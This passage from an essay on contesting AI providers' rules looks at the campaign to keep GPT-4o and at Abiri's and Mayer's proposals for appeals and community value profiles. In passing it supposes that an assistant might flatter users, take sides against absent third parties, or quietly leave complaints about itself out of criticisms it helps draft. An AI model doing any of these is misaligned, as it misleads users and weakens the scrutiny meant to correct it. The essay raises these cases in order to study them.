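Even when the users' campaign succeeded, it fell short of Pettit's standard. OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers, whose departure would have cost it money, and remained free to remove it at any time. That resembles Pettit's kind master more than effective contestation. Nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to weigh the users' reasons against the company's. This is the problem, rather than the users' defeat in February, since people can lose a fair challenge.

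### What contestation requires

Abiri proposes three elements that have to work together: a channel that people can easily use, review by a body they recognise as impartial, and remedies that correct the outcome and feed into the rules. The provider should not decide which cases the reviewers hear, and the reviewers must be able to see the relevant records. They should also have to answer substantial points within published deadlines and keep a public register of appeals and the changes that followed. The GPT-4o campaign had only fragments of such a process.

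| What Abiri asks for | What happened with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| A clear channel for challenges | Users relied on petitions, social media and a Reddit session |
| An impartial second look | OpenAI reviewed its own decision |
| A timely answer | OpenAI replied within days in 2025, but campaigners were still waiting in October 2026 |
| Remedies that feed into the rules | OpenAI restored the model for some users, then added tone controls to later ones |
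| A public record | Campaigners compiled their own, with over 1,300 testimonies by the count of the #Keep4o Community (2026) |

An assistant's default for handling quarrels would be harder to contest than the loss of a model. Appeals usually start with someone who knows a decision went against her, and the absent friend does not know that an assistant took sides. Each quarrel may also seem too minor to appeal. Abiri suggests petitions to amend a rule and regular reviews of recurring issues, which would suit this case better than individual appeals. A consumer group could petition on behalf of people who never use the assistant, using evidence from many quarrels.

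Mayer (2025) proposes in *Infrastructuring Contestability* that communities write the rules themselves. Each community would maintain a "value profile", a machine-readable statement of its values, rights and duties, and users would choose which profiles guide their assistant in which situations. One of Mayer's sample rules is that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. Members who disagree with a profile could "fork" it by copying it and changing what they dislike. All profiles would have to respect democratically adopted basic rules that protect things like human rights.

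This scheme could undo some of the harm done by personalisation. A community might decide that its assistants should always ask how the absent friend would describe a quarrel. Its members would then have a common rule to argue about, and a group that left would leave with a rule of its own. But the scheme is only a proposal, and Mayer warns that communities could become "value-silos", rich ones could dominate, and users could tire of managing profiles. It also leaves out the friend, because Mayer's procedure for resolving conflicts covers only users whose profiles clash in a shared space. Only the basic rules could protect her, for instance by barring assistants from confidently judging absent people, so somebody impartial would still have to hear challenges to those rules.

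### When AI supplies the objection

Mayer declares that Google's Gemini helped to connect the literature, structure the argument and polish the wording of a paper that attacks large AI companies' control over values. AI assistance therefore need not weaken an objection. But people may challenge AI rules using words, arguments and standards that AI gave them. This is the hardest problem for contestation, because their challenge would then be part of the loop it is supposed to check.

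Complaints that AI only helped to word are the least worrying. Lawyers draft complaints for their clients, and 量子位 cites reports that some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to organise what they wanted to say. Banning AI-written complaints would silence some people who have good complaints. But counting the letters can overstate the evidence. If the errors in any two letters have a correlation of ρ, *n* letters carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand letters carry about as much as ten independent ones. Reviewers should therefore ask people to disclose AI help, as Mayer did, and weigh the distinct reasons rather than the number of letters.

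Arguments borrowed from an assistant are more troublesome because it might leave some out. A user who asks her assistant to help her criticise it might get several complaints about its tone and none about how it treats friends who aren't in the conversation, and she would not know what was missing. Auditors could test for this by asking an assistant to draft complaints about its own provider and about a rival, then comparing their strength. Users could also consult another company's assistant, which would help if it omitted different complaints.

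Borrowed standards are a worse problem than borrowed wording, because someone can write a complaint herself and still judge by what an assistant taught her. People don't have to be completely independent to object. Children criticise their parents using principles they learned from them, and a user who learned from Claude that honesty is a form of care can object when Claude flatters her. But if she has learned that loyalty means agreement, she won't object on those grounds to an agreeable assistant. Disclosing AI's role in complaints and counting them carefully cannot reveal this problem, because the objection is never made.

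Only evidence from outside the conversation can remedy that. Abiri recommends representative panels that hear opposing sides. For an assistant's rules, a panel should include non-users and people affected by AI advice, and its members should record their initial views before consulting any AI. Providers could also keep retired models available for study, so that researchers can test whether old and new versions respond differently to the same disputes. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, though this does not by itself let outsiders use them.

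A panel can still absorb the standard it is supposed to judge. In the two-group model, non-users had moved about three-quarters of the way to the assistant's rule by the time they made up a tenth of the population. The absent friend's account of the quarrel would be less affected, because she knows why she cancelled the trip regardless of what everyone around her now believes about friendship.
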